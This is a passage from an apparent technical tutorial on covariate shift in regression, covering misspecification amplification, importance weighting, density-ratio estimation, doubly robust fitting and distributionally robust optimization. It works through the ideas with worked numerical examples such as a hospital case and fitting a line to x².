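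The norm constraint causes the problem because it forces a compromise between inputs, and source-only training favors the inputs that are common at the source. Kernel ridge regression avoids this without reweighting, but its penalty λ has to shrink as C grows. In the main example, the best λ is proportional to C^(−1/3), so at C = 1,000 it is a tenth of the best value without a shift. The resulting fit has a norm well above 1, which the constraint would not allow. Tuning λ on held-out source data would probably make it too large for the target. Kernel ridge regression needs no target data, but it does need an upper bound on C.

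This doesn't contradict Ge and colleagues, whose theorems fix the number of parameters and let n grow past a threshold. In a kernel class, the number of directions that the data can usefully estimate grows with n, so the problem never reaches that regime. Large neural networks may resemble the kernel case more than the fixed-parameter one, which would weaken the argument based on their size.

A similar difficulty arises for linear models with more inputs than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the source data exactly, and a common choice is the one with the smallest norm. Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, analyze this choice when the linear model is correct. They consider source inputs that vary strongly in k major directions and weakly in a large number of minor ones. If R is the effective number of minor directions,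 the part of the regret that comes from noise is roughly k/n + n/R. If the shift multiplies the variance of the inputs by a in the major directions and by b in the minor ones, that part becomes

a·k/n + b·n/R

With n = 60, k = 10, a = 2 and b = 0.1, the shift lowers the formula's value from 0.77 to 0.39 when R is 100, but raises it from 0.23 to 0.34 when R is 1,000. The same shift can therefore help a mildly overparameterized model and hurt a heavily overparameterized one. Mallinar and colleagues saw this reversal in simulations. In their experiments on real images, blurring the target images reduced these models' error and adding noise increased it.

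The fitting method can matter as much as the shift. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024) considers targets that vary substantially in the source's minor directions. In some such cases, ridge regression has a regret of at least order 1/√n. Principal component regression, which discards the minor directions before fitting, keeps the 1/n rate if the true signal lies mainly in the major ones. Both methods train on source data alone, but choosing between them requires some idea of where the target inputs will vary. In this high-dimensional setting, the optimal estimator in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* applies a linear transformation to the best source estimate, which can add some bias to reduce variance. The best transformation also depends on the target, through the second moments of its inputs.

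## How source-only training magnifies the model's error

When the linear model is wrong, source-only training can return a predictor that does far worse on the target distribution than another predictor in the same class. Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. The model's error is multiplied by a factor that depends on the density ratio, and more source data do not reduce it.

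Their results concern the target error, the mean squared gap between a predictor and the true regression function at the target:

E_T[(f(x) − μ(x))²]

The source error is the same average over source inputs. The learner chooses from a finite class of |F| functions, with all outputs and predictions between −1 and 1. The density ratio is at most C. The uniform model error is at most ε, so some function f̄ in the class has error at most ε² on both the source and the target. How much worse can the function picked by source-only training be?

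### The upper bound

With unlimited data, the bound takes two steps. Source-only training picks the function with the smallest source error, which cannot exceed the source error of f̄ and so is at most ε². Rewriting the target average as a weighted source average then gives

E_T[(f(x) − μ(x))²] = E_S[w(x)(f(x) − μ(x))²] ≤ C · E_S[(f(x) − μ(x))²] ≤ Cε²

With n examples, the learner may also misjudge which function has the smallest source error. Amortila and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

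target error ≤ C · (3ε² + 56 log(|F|/δ) / (3n))

The bound is thus of order Cε² + C log|F|/n. The statistical term, C log|F|/n, covers mistakes in ranking the functions, and these become rarer as the sample grows. The misspecification term, Cε², allows for the source error that the winning function can have even when the ranking is perfect, so it does not depend on n. (The factor of 3 comes from the finite-sample proof and is unnecessary with unlimited data.)

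With two functions, C = 25, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the statistical part of the bound falls from 0.17 with 10,000 examples to 0.0017 with a million, while the misspecification part stays at 0.75.

### Two functions are enough

Amortila and colleagues show that this upper bound is nearly tight by constructing a class of just two functions for which source-only training has a target error of almost Cε².

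In their construction, the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and every output is a fair coin flip between 0 and 1, so μ(x) = 0.5 everywhere. With C = 25, the target inputs are uniform on [0, 0.04]. For example, the source could be a general hospital where children, represented by that interval, make up 4% of patients, and the target could be a children's hospital. One candidate function is constant and slightly wrong on every input, while the other is exactly right on 96% of source inputs and badly wrong on the rest.

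| | Constant function | Uneven function |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for x ≤ 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Prediction for x > 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Source error | 0.0100 | 0.0096 |
| Target error | 0.0100 | 0.2401 |

Least squares picks the uneven function because its source error is slightly smaller, even though its target error is 24 times that of the constant function. As we raise the prediction of 0.99 toward 1, the target error approaches Cε² = 0.25. At exactly 1, the two functions have the same source error.

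The example works because the source error of ε² is an average of squared errors over the source inputs, so all of it can come from a share 1/C of them. The function is then off by √C·ε on those inputs, and the target may consist of only them. The construction requires √C·ε to be at most 0.5, since the prediction 0.5 + √C·ε may not exceed 1.

More source data makes the outcome worse here. With 10,000 source examples, the coin flips obscure the small difference in source error, and least squares picks the uneven function about 62% of the time. With a million examples, it picks that function more than 99% of the time.

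In Ge and colleagues' example of source-only maximum likelihood failing under misspecification, no function in the class has small error everywhere. The two-function construction shows that the failure persists even when the class contains such a function. This construction is still a worst case, with functions chosen to nearly tie, and Amortila and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in practice.

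A larger shift does not always do more damage. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, split the target error of a trained predictor f by comparing it with g, the best predictor in the class at the target:

E_T[(f − μ)²] = E_T[(g − μ)²] + E_T[(f − g)²] + 2E_T[(g − μ)(f − g)]

For the uneven function, with the constant function as g, the three terms are 0.01, 0.152 and 0.078. The last term is positive because g overshoots the truth and f overshoots g. If the two deviations had opposite signs, the term would be negative, which Tang and colleagues call de-amplification. A negative last term can at most cancel the middle one, because no function in the class has lower target error than g. For linear models the last term is exactly zero, which is why the model error in the first hospital example split exactly into 2.8 and 0.6.

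Tang and colleagues also tested algorithms that choose their own training inputs. In two of their three experiments, on locating sound sources and on drug concentrations in the blood, the method with the lowest error when the model was wrong chose training inputs further from the target distribution than any other method did. They attribute this to de-amplification, but the evidence for that explanation is indirect.

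### How bad it gets for linear models

A linear class contains far more than two functions, and its structure gives a second bound that can be much smaller than Cε². Let b be the weights of the line that stays within ε of μ, and let Δ(x) = μ(x) − bᵀx be what that line misses. Write Σ_S for E_S[xxᵀ] and Σ_T for E_T[xxᵀ]. The formula for the best linear fit gives

β_S − b = Σ_S⁻¹ E_S[xΔ(x)]

The difference, which we can call v, is the best linear fit to Δ itself. A least-squares fit never has a larger mean square than the function it approximates, so

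E_S[(vᵀx)²] ≤ E_S[Δ(x)²] ≤ ε²

The same quantity at the target is vᵀΣ_T v, which is at most λ times vᵀΣ_S v, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ_S⁻¹Σ_T. It is therefore at most λε². The gap between the source line and the truth is vᵀx − Δ(x), and the root mean square of a difference is at most the sum of the two root mean squares. Hence

√(target error) ≤ ε(1 + √λ)

The trace of this matrix gave the extra data that a shift requires when the model is correct. When the model is wrong, the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ, limits the target error. λ is never larger than C and can be far smaller. In the earlier example with ten normally distributed inputs, halving the spread at the target makes C = 1,024 but λ = 0.25. The bound on the root target error is then 1.5ε, compared with 32ε from the density ratio. If the mean moves by 10 instead, C is infinite, but the eigenvalue bound is about 11ε.

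Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use a version of the argument that holds at each input separately:

|β_Sᵀx − μ(x)| ≤ ε(1 + √(xᵀΣ_S⁻¹x))

For a straight line and source inputs uniform on [0, 1], xᵀΣ_S⁻¹x equals 4 − 12x + 12x², which peaks at 4 at the two ends. So if some line matches the true function to within ε on the interval, the source line is off by at most 3ε there. For x², the error is smaller than this bound allows. The source line's largest gap is 1/6 and ε is 1/8, so its squared error is at most (16/9)ε² on any target in the interval, however large C is. On [0.9, 1], where C is 10, the target error is 0.0151, slightly below ε².

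Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved that a learner who can choose the source inputs can lower the peak of xᵀΣ_S⁻¹x to d, the number of weights, but no further. For a line on [0, 1], placing half of the inputs at each end lowers the peak from 4, its value for uniform inputs, to 2. This choice protects against the worst true function but can increase the error for others. For x², it gives the line y = x, whose largest error is 1/4, at x = 1/2, compared with 1/6 for uniform inputs.

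Source-only training can still greatly magnify a linear model's error when a few source inputs lie far from the rest. In the invented example below, C is again 25 and ε is again 0.1, because no line comes closer to μ than the constant 0.

| x | Source share | Target share | μ(x) | Best line for the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 50% | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| −1 | 48% | 0% | −0.1 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 48% | 0% | 0.1 | 0.05 |
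| 4 | 2% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The common inputs at −1 and 1 raise the fitted slope to 0.05, which puts the line off by 0.3 at −4 and 4. Its target error is 0.09, or 9ε², while the constant 0 has a target error of only ε². The eigenvalue λ is 10, so the bound allows a root error of up to 0.42. If the outer inputs lie at ±(√C − 1) and make up a share 1/C of the source, the target error is (1 + √C)²/4 times ε². That factor is about 30 when C is 100, and it grows without limit as C increases. A linear model is therefore safe from large amplification only if λ is small. This condition involves only averages of the inputs and their products, whereas the bound on C concerns every region of the input space.

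With many inputs, some amplification can remain even under the best choice of source inputs. Lattimore and colleagues study a learner that queries inputs one at a time, without noise, and must find one whose output is within δ of the highest. For some sets of inputs with d features, every method needs at least

½ exp((d − 1)/8 · (ε/δ)²)

queries. With 161 features and δ barely above ε, that is more than 240 million. If the learner accepts an error of about 38ε, roughly a thousand well-chosen queries are enough. Lattimore and colleagues point out that this difficulty disappears when the learner is judged by its average error on the distribution that supplied its data. That error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d multiplying ε².

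### Why other standard rules do not escape

In the two-function example, a better learning rule could succeed because the class contains a function that does well on both distributions. A bound on the source error alone does not guarantee that such a function exists. If the class contains only the uneven function, its smallest source error is still below ε², but any learner restricted to the class has a target error of 0.24, even though its regret is zero.

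The same thing can happen with lines. If μ(x) alternates rapidly between 0.01 and 0.99 for x below 0.04 and equals 0.5 elsewhere, the constant line at 0.5 has a source error of 0.0096, but no line has a target error much below 0.24. Amplification is therefore unavoidable for any learner that must return a line, however it uses the source data.

When the uniform error is small, the rule does matter, and Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which avoids amplification. They also explain why several established rules don't avoid it. Audibert's star algorithm first finds the function with the smallest source error, then looks for the best mixture of that function with another in the class. Mixtures improve on ordinary least squares in some misspecified problems without a shift. In the two-function example, with the source errors exactly tied, the best mixture weights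 the two functions equally. It is off by 0.3 on the target, so its error is 0.09 instead of 0.25. In general the error is (1 + √C)²ε²/4, which still grows in proportion to C when C is large. The same calculation applies to other methods that average functions from the class.

Changing the loss does not remove the problem either. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (Li, Han and Jun, 2026) shows that least squares can choose badly even without a shift when judged by the mean absolute gap. Suppose the truth is 0 everywhere. One function predicts 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, and the other predicts 0.05 everywhere. Least squares picks the constant function because its mean squared gap is smaller (0.0025 against 0.01), although its mean absolute gap is five times as large (0.05 against 0.01). In examples of this kind, the ratio between the mean absolute gaps has no upper limit.

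Li and colleagues analyze a different rule, sign betting. Given enough data, its mean absolute gap is at most three times the smallest in the class, and they prove that no learner confined to the class can guarantee a smaller factor. But the guarantee applies only to the source distribution. In Amortila and colleagues' construction, the mean absolute gap at the source is 0.1 for the constant function and about 0.02 for the uneven one. Because 0.1 is more than three times 0.02, sign betting would also have to pick the uneven function, with the same target error of 0.24.

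Since ε bounds the largest gap, an alternative is to choose the function whose largest error on the source data is smallest. Amortila and colleagues expect this rule, known as L∞ regression, to avoid amplification when the noise is uniformly distributed over a fixed range. With other kinds of noise, it can fail even if the class contains the true function. In their example, a single input has output 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the candidate predictions are 1/4 and 1/2. Once the data include both outcomes, the correct prediction of 1/4 has a largest error of 3/4, while 1/2 has a largest error of only 1/2, so the rule selects 1/2 no matter how much data there is.

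## Reweighting the source data when the target is known

When the linear model is wrong, source-only training fits a line to the source's input distribution instead of the target's. A learner that knows the target's input distribution can correct for this by weighting some source examples more than others, without needing any outcomes from the target.

### Turning a source average into a target average

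The method is called importance weighting, and it rests on an identity. Under covariate shift, any function g of the input and output satisfies

E_T[g(x, y)] = E_S[w(x) g(x, y)]

where w(x) is the density ratio, as long as every input that occurs at the target can also occur at the source. If g is the squared loss of a line, the left side is the line's target risk, and the right side is an average that the learner can estimate from source data. The learner multiplies each source example's loss by its density ratio and minimizes the result:

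β̂_w = the β that minimizes (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)(yᵢ − βᵀxᵢ)²

For any fixed β, the expected value of this weighted average equals the target risk. With unlimited data, the weighted fit is therefore β_T, the best line for the target.

In the hospital example, the weights 0.5, 1 and 2 turn the source's mix of patients into the target's, so the fitted line moves from 2 + 3x to 1 + 4x and the regret falls from 0.6 to 0. When the true function is x², with source inputs uniform on [0, 1] and target inputs uniform on [0.9, 1], the weight is 10 on the target interval and 0 elsewhere. The weighted fit therefore uses only about a tenth of the source data and converges to 1.9x − 0.9017, while the unweighted fit converges to x − 1/6.

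Weighting also prevents misspecification amplification if there is enough data. In Amortila and colleagues' two-function construction, the weighted source error of each function equals its target error. The learner therefore picks the constant function, with an error of 0.01 instead of 0.24.

Survey statisticians already used this kind of weighting and called it pseudo-maximum likelihood. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) examines which weights are best for prediction. As the sample grows, the density ratio is the optimal weight if the model is misspecified, while equal weights are optimal if it is correct. For moderate samples, the best weights lie between these two.

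### The guarantee under a wrong model

Ge and colleagues extend part of this result to finite samples. Their Proposition 5.1 states that in some misspecified problems source-only maximum likelihood converges to the wrong parameter while the weighted version converges to the right one. Theorem 5.2 bounds the regret of the weighted version. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, once n passes a threshold,

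Regret_T(β̂_w) ≤ c · Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

The two matrices are evaluated at the target's best parameter:

G_w = E_S[w(x)² ∇ℓ ∇ℓᵀ] and H_w = E_T[∇²ℓ]

For linear regression, H_w is E_T[xxᵀ] and G_w is E_S[w(x)²(y − β_Tᵀx)² xxᵀ]. The covariance of the weighted estimate is roughly H_w⁻¹G_wH_w⁻¹/n. An error δ in the estimate adds δᵀH_wδ to the expected squared loss on the target, so the expected regret is roughly tr(H_w⁻¹G_w)/n. In the hospital example the trace is about 7.4, so the expected regret is about 0.07 with 100 source patients and keeps falling as 1/n, while the regret of source-only training levels off at 0.6.

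Theorem 5.3 gives a lower bound of the same order, Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹)/n, that applies to every estimator. But it holds only for particular input distributions and model classes that Ge and colleagues constructed, whereas their lower bound for correct models holds for any class that meets some regularity conditions. They explain that a general result is hard to obtain for misspecified models because it would have to describe how the truth can differ from the model class. Weighting is therefore minimax optimal, in the classical sense where the truth varies, for some misspecified problems, but another method may do better in others.

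When the model is correct, there is no bias for weighting to remove. Weighting only makes the fit depend more on some examples, which raises the variance if the noise is equally large everywhere. Ge and colleagues show that Tr(G_w H_w⁻¹) is then never smaller than Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹), the corresponding quantity for source-only training.

In the earlier example with ten normally distributed inputs, moving the mean by 3 gives a trace of 19 without weighting. With weighting, the trace is about 103,000 because the ratio grows exponentially in the direction of the shift. A few extreme source examples would determine the weighted fit almost entirely. Theorem 5.2 does not cover this case, since it requires a bounded ratio, but the large-sample variance formula still applies.

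### Between no weighting and full weighting

Even when the model is wrong, removing the bias may not be worth the added variance. For x² with the target [0.9, 1] and an output noise variance of 1, the weighted fit has an expected regret of about 20/n, because only a tenth of the examples get any weight. Source-only training has an expected regret of about 0.015 + 3.4/n, so it does better until n reaches roughly 1,100.

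A common compromise is to raise the density ratio to a power between 0 (no weighting) and 1 (full weighting). Intermediate powers pull extreme weights toward 1, which lowers the variance but leaves some of the bias.

Suppose the target inputs have density 10x⁹ on [0, 1], so most of them lie near 1 and the largest ratio is again 10. The table gives the approximate expected regret for each power when the true function is x² and the noise variance is 1.

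| Source examples | a = 0 | a = 1/3 | a = 2/3 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| 1,000 | 0.0147 | 0.0054 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |
| 10,000 | 0.0119 | 0.0011 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| 100,000 | 0.0116 | 0.0006 | 0.00012 | 0.00008 |

The best of the four powers rises from 0 to 1 as the sample grows, as Shimodaira's result suggests. However, a power between 0 and 1 is a compromise only when the weights vary gradually. If the target is [0.9, 1], every positive power discards the same 90% of the data.

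The best power of the density ratio depends on the noise and on how wrong the model is, neither of which the learner knows. Shimodaira selects the weights by an information criterion that estimates the expected loss. Another option is cross-validation with the held-out losses weighted by the density ratio.

Zhang and colleagues average over many powers instead of selecting one. Their criterion combines the distance between the averaged fit and the fully weighted fit, measured at the target, with a variance penalty. If the model is wrong, the averaged fit's target error approaches that of the best possible average of the candidates. If the model is correct and the penalty grows with n, nearly all the weight goes to powers near 0. The learner doesn't have to know whether the model is correct. The proofs assume a bounded density ratio, and in the misspecified case the error in estimating that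 ratio must be small compared with the best average's target error.

### Estimating the density ratio

The learner rarely knows w(x), but can estimate it from samples of source and target inputs. *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift* argues that estimating each density separately and dividing tends to work poorly because density estimation is itself a hard problem. Dividing also magnifies the errors wherever the estimated source density is close to zero.

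Direct methods estimate the ratio without either density. One of them, least-squares importance fitting, chooses a function s that is close to w on average over the source inputs. The squared distance expands as

½E_S[(s(x) − w(x))²] = ½E_S[s(x)²] − E_T[s(x)] + a constant

The middle term is an average over the target because E_S[w(x)s(x)] = E_T[s(x)]. The learner can use samples to estimate both terms that involve s, so it can minimize their sum without knowing w.

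The ratio p_T(x)/p_S(x) can also be estimated by classification, which Lei, Hu and Lee (2021) recommend for its simplicity in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*. The learner labels source inputs 0 and target inputs 1, in equal proportions, and fits a function α(x) to predict the label. The best such function is p_T(x)/(p_S(x) + p_T(x)), so the ratio is α(x)/(1 − α(x)). Patients with two failing organs make up 20% of the source and 40% of the target, which gives α = 2/3 and the correct ratio of 2.

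Either way, errors in the estimated weights carry over into the fit. Kato and colleagues point out that flexible ratio estimates typically converge more slowly than 1/√n, which can slow the weighted regression too. According to *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026), small errors in the weights have no first-order effect on the regret if the model class contains the best possible predictor. Accurate weights therefore matter most when the model is wrong, which is also when the learner needs to reweight.

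*High-Dimensional Nonsparse Regression under Covariate Shift via Importance-Weighted Partial Least Squares* (2026) derives the variance of one method when the weights are estimated using a target sample. Estimating the weights need not increase the part of the variance that comes from the source sample, but the target sample is also random and adds a second part.

Some of the variation in the weights may also be unnecessary, because an input that differs between two hospitals makes the weights more uneven even if it has no bearing on the outcome. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) computes the ratio from a summary of the inputs. If the summary keeps everything in the inputs that is relevant to the outcome, this can lower the expected target risk in large samples, even with a misspecified model. But the learner has to find such a summary from source data, and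 leaving out a relevant input could bring back the bias.

### Inputs that are rare or absent at the source

Some density ratios have no upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of source inputs uniform on [0, 1] and a target density of −log x. The ratio is also −log x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0. Standard kernel methods cannot represent this ratio exactly because they fit only bounded functions.

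Liu and colleagues therefore first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of source and target. For an equal mixture it is

v(x) = 2w(x) / (w(x) + 1)

The quantity v = 2w/(1 + w) never exceeds 2, however large the weight w becomes. The method caps the estimate of v slightly below 2, then converts it back with w = v/(2 − v). The cap is necessary because the conversion is very sensitive near 2. For example, v is 1.980 when w is 100 and 1.998 when w is 1,000, so an error of under 1% in v can change w tenfold.

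The method requires the ratio to have a finite moment of some order above 2, as −log x does. The number of unlabeled inputs must also grow as a power of the number of labeled examples. The regression estimate then converges at a near-optimal rate for a range of smoothness levels, and a larger power widens that range. Hospitals might have enough unlabeled inputs, since they often have many more patient records than complete outcomes.

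These results assume a flexible class of functions, where misspecification means something different. *Spectral Algorithms in Misspecified Regression* studies weighted kernel methods when the true function lies outside the class but functions in the class can come arbitrarily close to it. For example, length of stay might jump at some lactate level when the class contains only continuous functions. With enough data and a shrinking penalty, the weighted fit still converges to the truth, so misspecification slows convergence but leaves no permanent error. For unbounded ratios, the paper truncates the weights at a level that depends on the sample size and proves convergence for misspecified problems too. A straight line fitted to x² cannot converge to the truth in this way, because no line comes arbitrarily close to the curve.

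Weighting cannot supply inputs that the source lacks, a weakness it shares with White's test. If the source and target intervals in the x² example are swapped, the ratio is 0.1 at every source input, so every example receives the same weight and the fit does not change. The learner could detect the problem from the weights only by noticing that they average 0.1 instead of 1.

When a model can fit every training point exactly, the weights also don't change which models minimize the loss, because an exact fit has zero loss under any weights.

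### Adding a model of the outcome

Weighting uses the target inputs only to compute the ratio. A doubly robust method also predicts the missing target outcomes. Kato and colleagues first estimate the true regression function with a flexible method, which gives f̂, and estimate the density ratio, which gives ŵ. They then choose the line g that minimizes an estimate of

E_T[(f̂(x) − g(x))²] + E_S[ŵ(x){(y − g(x))² − (f̂(x) − g(x))²}]

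The first term fits the line to the predicted outcomes of the target patients. The second uses real outcomes from the source to correct mistakes in those predictions. If ŵ is accurate, the two terms containing f̂ cancel and the ordinary weighted loss remains. If f̂ is accurate, the correction is the same for every line, apart from sampling error, so errors in ŵ don't bias the fit. So the method finds the target's best line if either estimate converges to the truth.

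If both estimates are slightly wrong, the resulting bias depends on the product of their errors. If each error shrinks somewhat faster than n^(−1/4), their product shrinks faster than 1/√n, which is enough for the line to converge at the usual rate. To avoid a further bias from reusing data, Kato and colleagues split the sample, estimate f̂ and ŵ on one half, and fit the line on the other, then swap the halves and repeat.

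They tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 source examples and 500 target inputs. In one design, the true function included squares and a product of the two inputs, which the fitted linear model omitted. With independent inputs, the mean squared prediction error was 7.3 for ordinary least squares, 3.8 for weighted least squares and 3.1 for the doubly robust fit. In another design, where the true function was an S-shaped probability curve, the three methods had nearly equal errors and weighting gave no improvement.

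Kernel ridge regression, the flexible method, had an error of 1.03 in the first design, close to the noise variance of 1. If such a method is available, the doubly robust line is useful mainly when the application calls for a linear model, perhaps because doctors need to read its coefficients. Kato and colleagues also propose a version that uses the linear model in place of f̂. This version reduces the bias from errors in the weights, but it is not doubly robust and requires the density ratio estimate to converge to the true ratio.

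### Shrinking the fit for one target

Lei and colleagues reduce the variance by shrinking the fitted coefficients. They consider only estimators that are linear in the source outcomes, such as least squares and ridge regression, and look for the one with the smallest worst-case regret at a known target. The worst case is over all true coefficient vectors of length at most r, so this is "minimax" in the classical sense.

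When the linear model is correct, they start from ordinary least squares and multiply the coefficients by a matrix C. For noise variance σ², the worst-case regret is

r² · ‖(C − I)ᵀΣ_T(C − I)‖ + (σ²/n) · Tr(C Σ_S⁻¹ Cᵀ Σ_T)

where ‖·‖ is the largest eigenvalue and Σ_S is computed from the observed source inputs. The first term is the squared bias from shrinking, and the second is the variance. A computer can minimize this sum efficiently, using unlabeled target inputs to estimate Σ_T.

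The solution is simple if the source and target inputs vary along the same independent directions. If the target's second moment in direction i is tᵢ, the estimator multiplies the coefficient in that direction by 1 − k/√tᵢ, or by zero if that is negative. The constant k depends on r, the noise and the sample size. With k = 1, the estimator halves the coefficient in a direction with tᵢ = 4 and sets it to zero in a direction with tᵢ = 0.25, because errors there hardly affect the target. In this setting, its worst-case regret is at most 1.25 times the smallest that any estimator can achieve. Ridge regression instead shrinks coefficients most where the source varies least, even if the target varies strongly there. Lei and colleagues construct a problem in which ridge regression is worse by a factor of order d^(1/4), even with its penalty tuned.

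When the truth is nonlinear, they replace ordinary least squares with importance-weighted least squares, which is centered on the target's best linear fit in large samples. They estimate its covariance and again choose C to minimize the worst-case sum of squared bias and variance. Weighting removes the bias from misspecification, and shrinking adds a little bias but reduces variance by more. As n grows, the resulting estimator's worst-case regret matches the lowest that any linear estimator can achieve.

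In a simulation with 50 inputs and 2,000 source examples, the true function was a small random neural network. Importance weighting had lower regret than ordinary least squares but higher regret than plain ridge regression, which does not correct for the shift. The combined method had the lowest regret of the four. Lei and colleagues tuned the methods on 500 labeled target examples, which a learner with only unlabeled target inputs would not have. Still, the results suggest that for samples of this size, controlling the variance can matter more than correcting the mix of inputs.

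All these methods need information about one target, either its density ratio or a sample of its inputs. Correcting for one target can make the model worse on another. In the hospital example, weighting for the target raises the risk on the source's mix of patients from 3.8 to 4.4. A developer who sends one model to many hospitals has no single set of weights to use and would have to prepare for the worst set within some limits.

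## Minimizing the worst-case risk over a set of targets

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) chooses the model with the smallest worst-case risk over a set of possible targets, called the ambiguity set. The learner needs a description of the possible targets but no data from any of them. Kuhn and colleagues credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known.

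### The game and its guarantee

DRO is a game between the learner and an imagined adversary. The learner picks a predictor f, and the adversary then picks the distribution in the ambiguity set 𝒫 on which f does worst. The learner therefore minimizes

V(f) = max over P in 𝒫 of R_P(f)

If f̂ is the minimizer, then

R_P(f̂) ≤ V(f̂) for every P in 𝒫

and no other predictor in the class has a lower ceiling. With a finite source sample, the learner can only estimate V, so estimation error comes on top.

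Risk is an average, so the risk on a mixture of two targets is the average of their risks, weighted by their shares of the mixture. The ceiling on risk therefore holds for mixtures as well. In the hospital example with two possible mixes of patients, the line 1.6 + 3.5x has a risk of 3.94 at any hospital where 40% of patients have one failing organ and between 20% and 40% have two.

On a particular target, f̂ may still do worse than source-only training. At the source's own mix of patients, the robust line has a risk of 3.94, while the source-only line, 2 + 3x, has a risk of 3.8. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that DRO may not beat source-only training when the shift is not the worst one.

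The guarantee does not cover targets outside the set. For example, in a ward where every patient has exactly one failing organ, the robust line has a risk of 5.41, which exceeds both its ceiling and the risk of 5 from source-only training.

### The best line against every input distribution

Suppose again that the output is exactly x² and the source inputs are uniform on [0, 1], but the target may now be any distribution on [0, 1]. The adversary can put all the probability on the single input where a line is furthest from the curve. The worst-case risk of a line is therefore its largest squared gap, and the learner has to solve

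min over a, b of max over x in [0, 1] of (x² − a − bx)²

The solution is x − 1/8. Its gap from the curve is

x² − (x − 1/8) = (x − 1/2)² − 1/8

which is 1/8 at x = 0, −1/8 at x = 1/2 and 1/8 again at x = 1. A line with a smaller largest gap would have to be higher than x − 1/8 at both ends and lower in the middle, which no straight line can be. The source-only line x − 1/6 is off by up to 1/6, so DRO lowers the worst squared error from 1/36 to 1/64.

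The adversary's best strategy is to place a quarter of the inputs at 0, half at 1/2 and a quarter at 1. The best linear fit under this distribution is x − 1/8, with a squared error of 1/64 at all three points. A learner who knew this target distribution in advance could do no better, so the order in which the learner and the adversary choose makes no difference here.

| Target inputs | Error of x − 1/6 (source-only) | Error of x − 1/8 (robust) |
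|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.0056 | 0.0073 |
| Uniform on [0.9, 1] | 0.0151 | 0.0068 |
| Uniform on [0.4, 0.6] | 0.0064 | 0.0148 |
| Worst distribution on [0, 1] | 0.0278 | 0.0156 |

The robust line more than halves the error on [0.9, 1] and more than doubles it on [0.4, 0.6]. Both errors are below the ceiling of 0.0156. At x = 2, outside the set, the line's squared error is about 4.5.

With no restriction on the distribution, DRO becomes robust optimization, which guards against the worst single value of the uncertain quantity. Kuhn and colleagues describe it as often too conservative because it treats every possible value alike. A smaller ambiguity set can exclude targets that put all their probability on one point.

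### Ways to limit the adversary

The main kinds of ambiguity set differ in what they let the adversary do to the source distribution.

| Ambiguity set | What the adversary may do | Can it add inputs the source lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Capped density ratio | Make any kind of case up to C times as common | No |
| f-divergence ball | Change how common cases are, within a total budget | Usually not |
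| Wasserstein ball | Move cases to other values, within a total distance | Yes |
| Moment set | Use any distribution with given averages, such as a mean and variance | Yes |
| Groups | Mix the distributions of named groups | No |
| Parametric reweighting | Combine a fixed list of weighting functions | No |

*Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) calls Wasserstein and f-divergence balls the canonical choices for the set of targets. Early work mostly used moment sets, but Kuhn and colleagues note that very different distributions can share the same moments. A moment set therefore includes implausible targets that a large source sample could rule out.

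### Capping the density ratio

Suppose the learner assumes covariate shift with a density ratio of at most C. Write r(x) for the expected loss of f at input x. The adversary chooses weights w(x) between 0 and C that average 1 over the source, to maximize E_S[w(x)r(x)]. It does this by giving weight C to the inputs with the highest expected loss, until they make up a share α = 1/C of the source, and zero to the rest. The worst-case risk is therefore the average loss over that share. In finance, this quantity is called conditional value at risk (CVaR).

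A short calculation removes the adversary from the problem. Write (z)₊ for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise. Since the weights average 1, any threshold η satisfies

E_S[w r] = η + E_S[w(r − η)] ≤ η + (1/α) E_S[(r − η)₊]

The two sides are equal if w is the adversary's best choice and η is the loss that separates the worst share α from the rest. Hence

worst-case risk = min over η of { η + (1/α) E_S[(r(x) − η)₊] }

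The learner can now minimize over the model's weights and η together. For a linear model with squared loss this is a convex problem, so a standard solver can find the global minimum.

For x² with uniform source inputs, the cap moves the robust line gradually from the source-only answer to x − 1/8:

| Largest density ratio C | Robust line | Its worst-case error | Worst-case error of x − 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
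| 1 | x − 0.167 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 2 | x − 0.161 | 0.0095 | 0.0096 |
| 10 | x − 0.136 | 0.0142 | 0.0205 |
| No limit | x − 0.125 | 0.0156 | 0.0278 |

When C is 2, DRO lowers the worst-case risk by less than 1%, so source-only training is nearly as good. When C is 10, which is large enough for the set to include the target [0.9, 1], DRO lowers it by about 30%.

Duchi and Namkoong interpret the cap as a minimum subpopulation size. A target has a density ratio of at most 1/α exactly when it is a subpopulation making up at least a fraction α of the source. A developer worried about any group larger than 10% of the patients can therefore set α to 0.1 without specifying the groups.

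### Divergence balls and why they stress high losses

An f-divergence ball limits an average of the density ratio instead of its largest value:

E_S[f(w)] ≤ ρ

Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that an unchanged distribution costs nothing, and ρ is the radius of the ball. Duchi and Namkoong work mainly with the family

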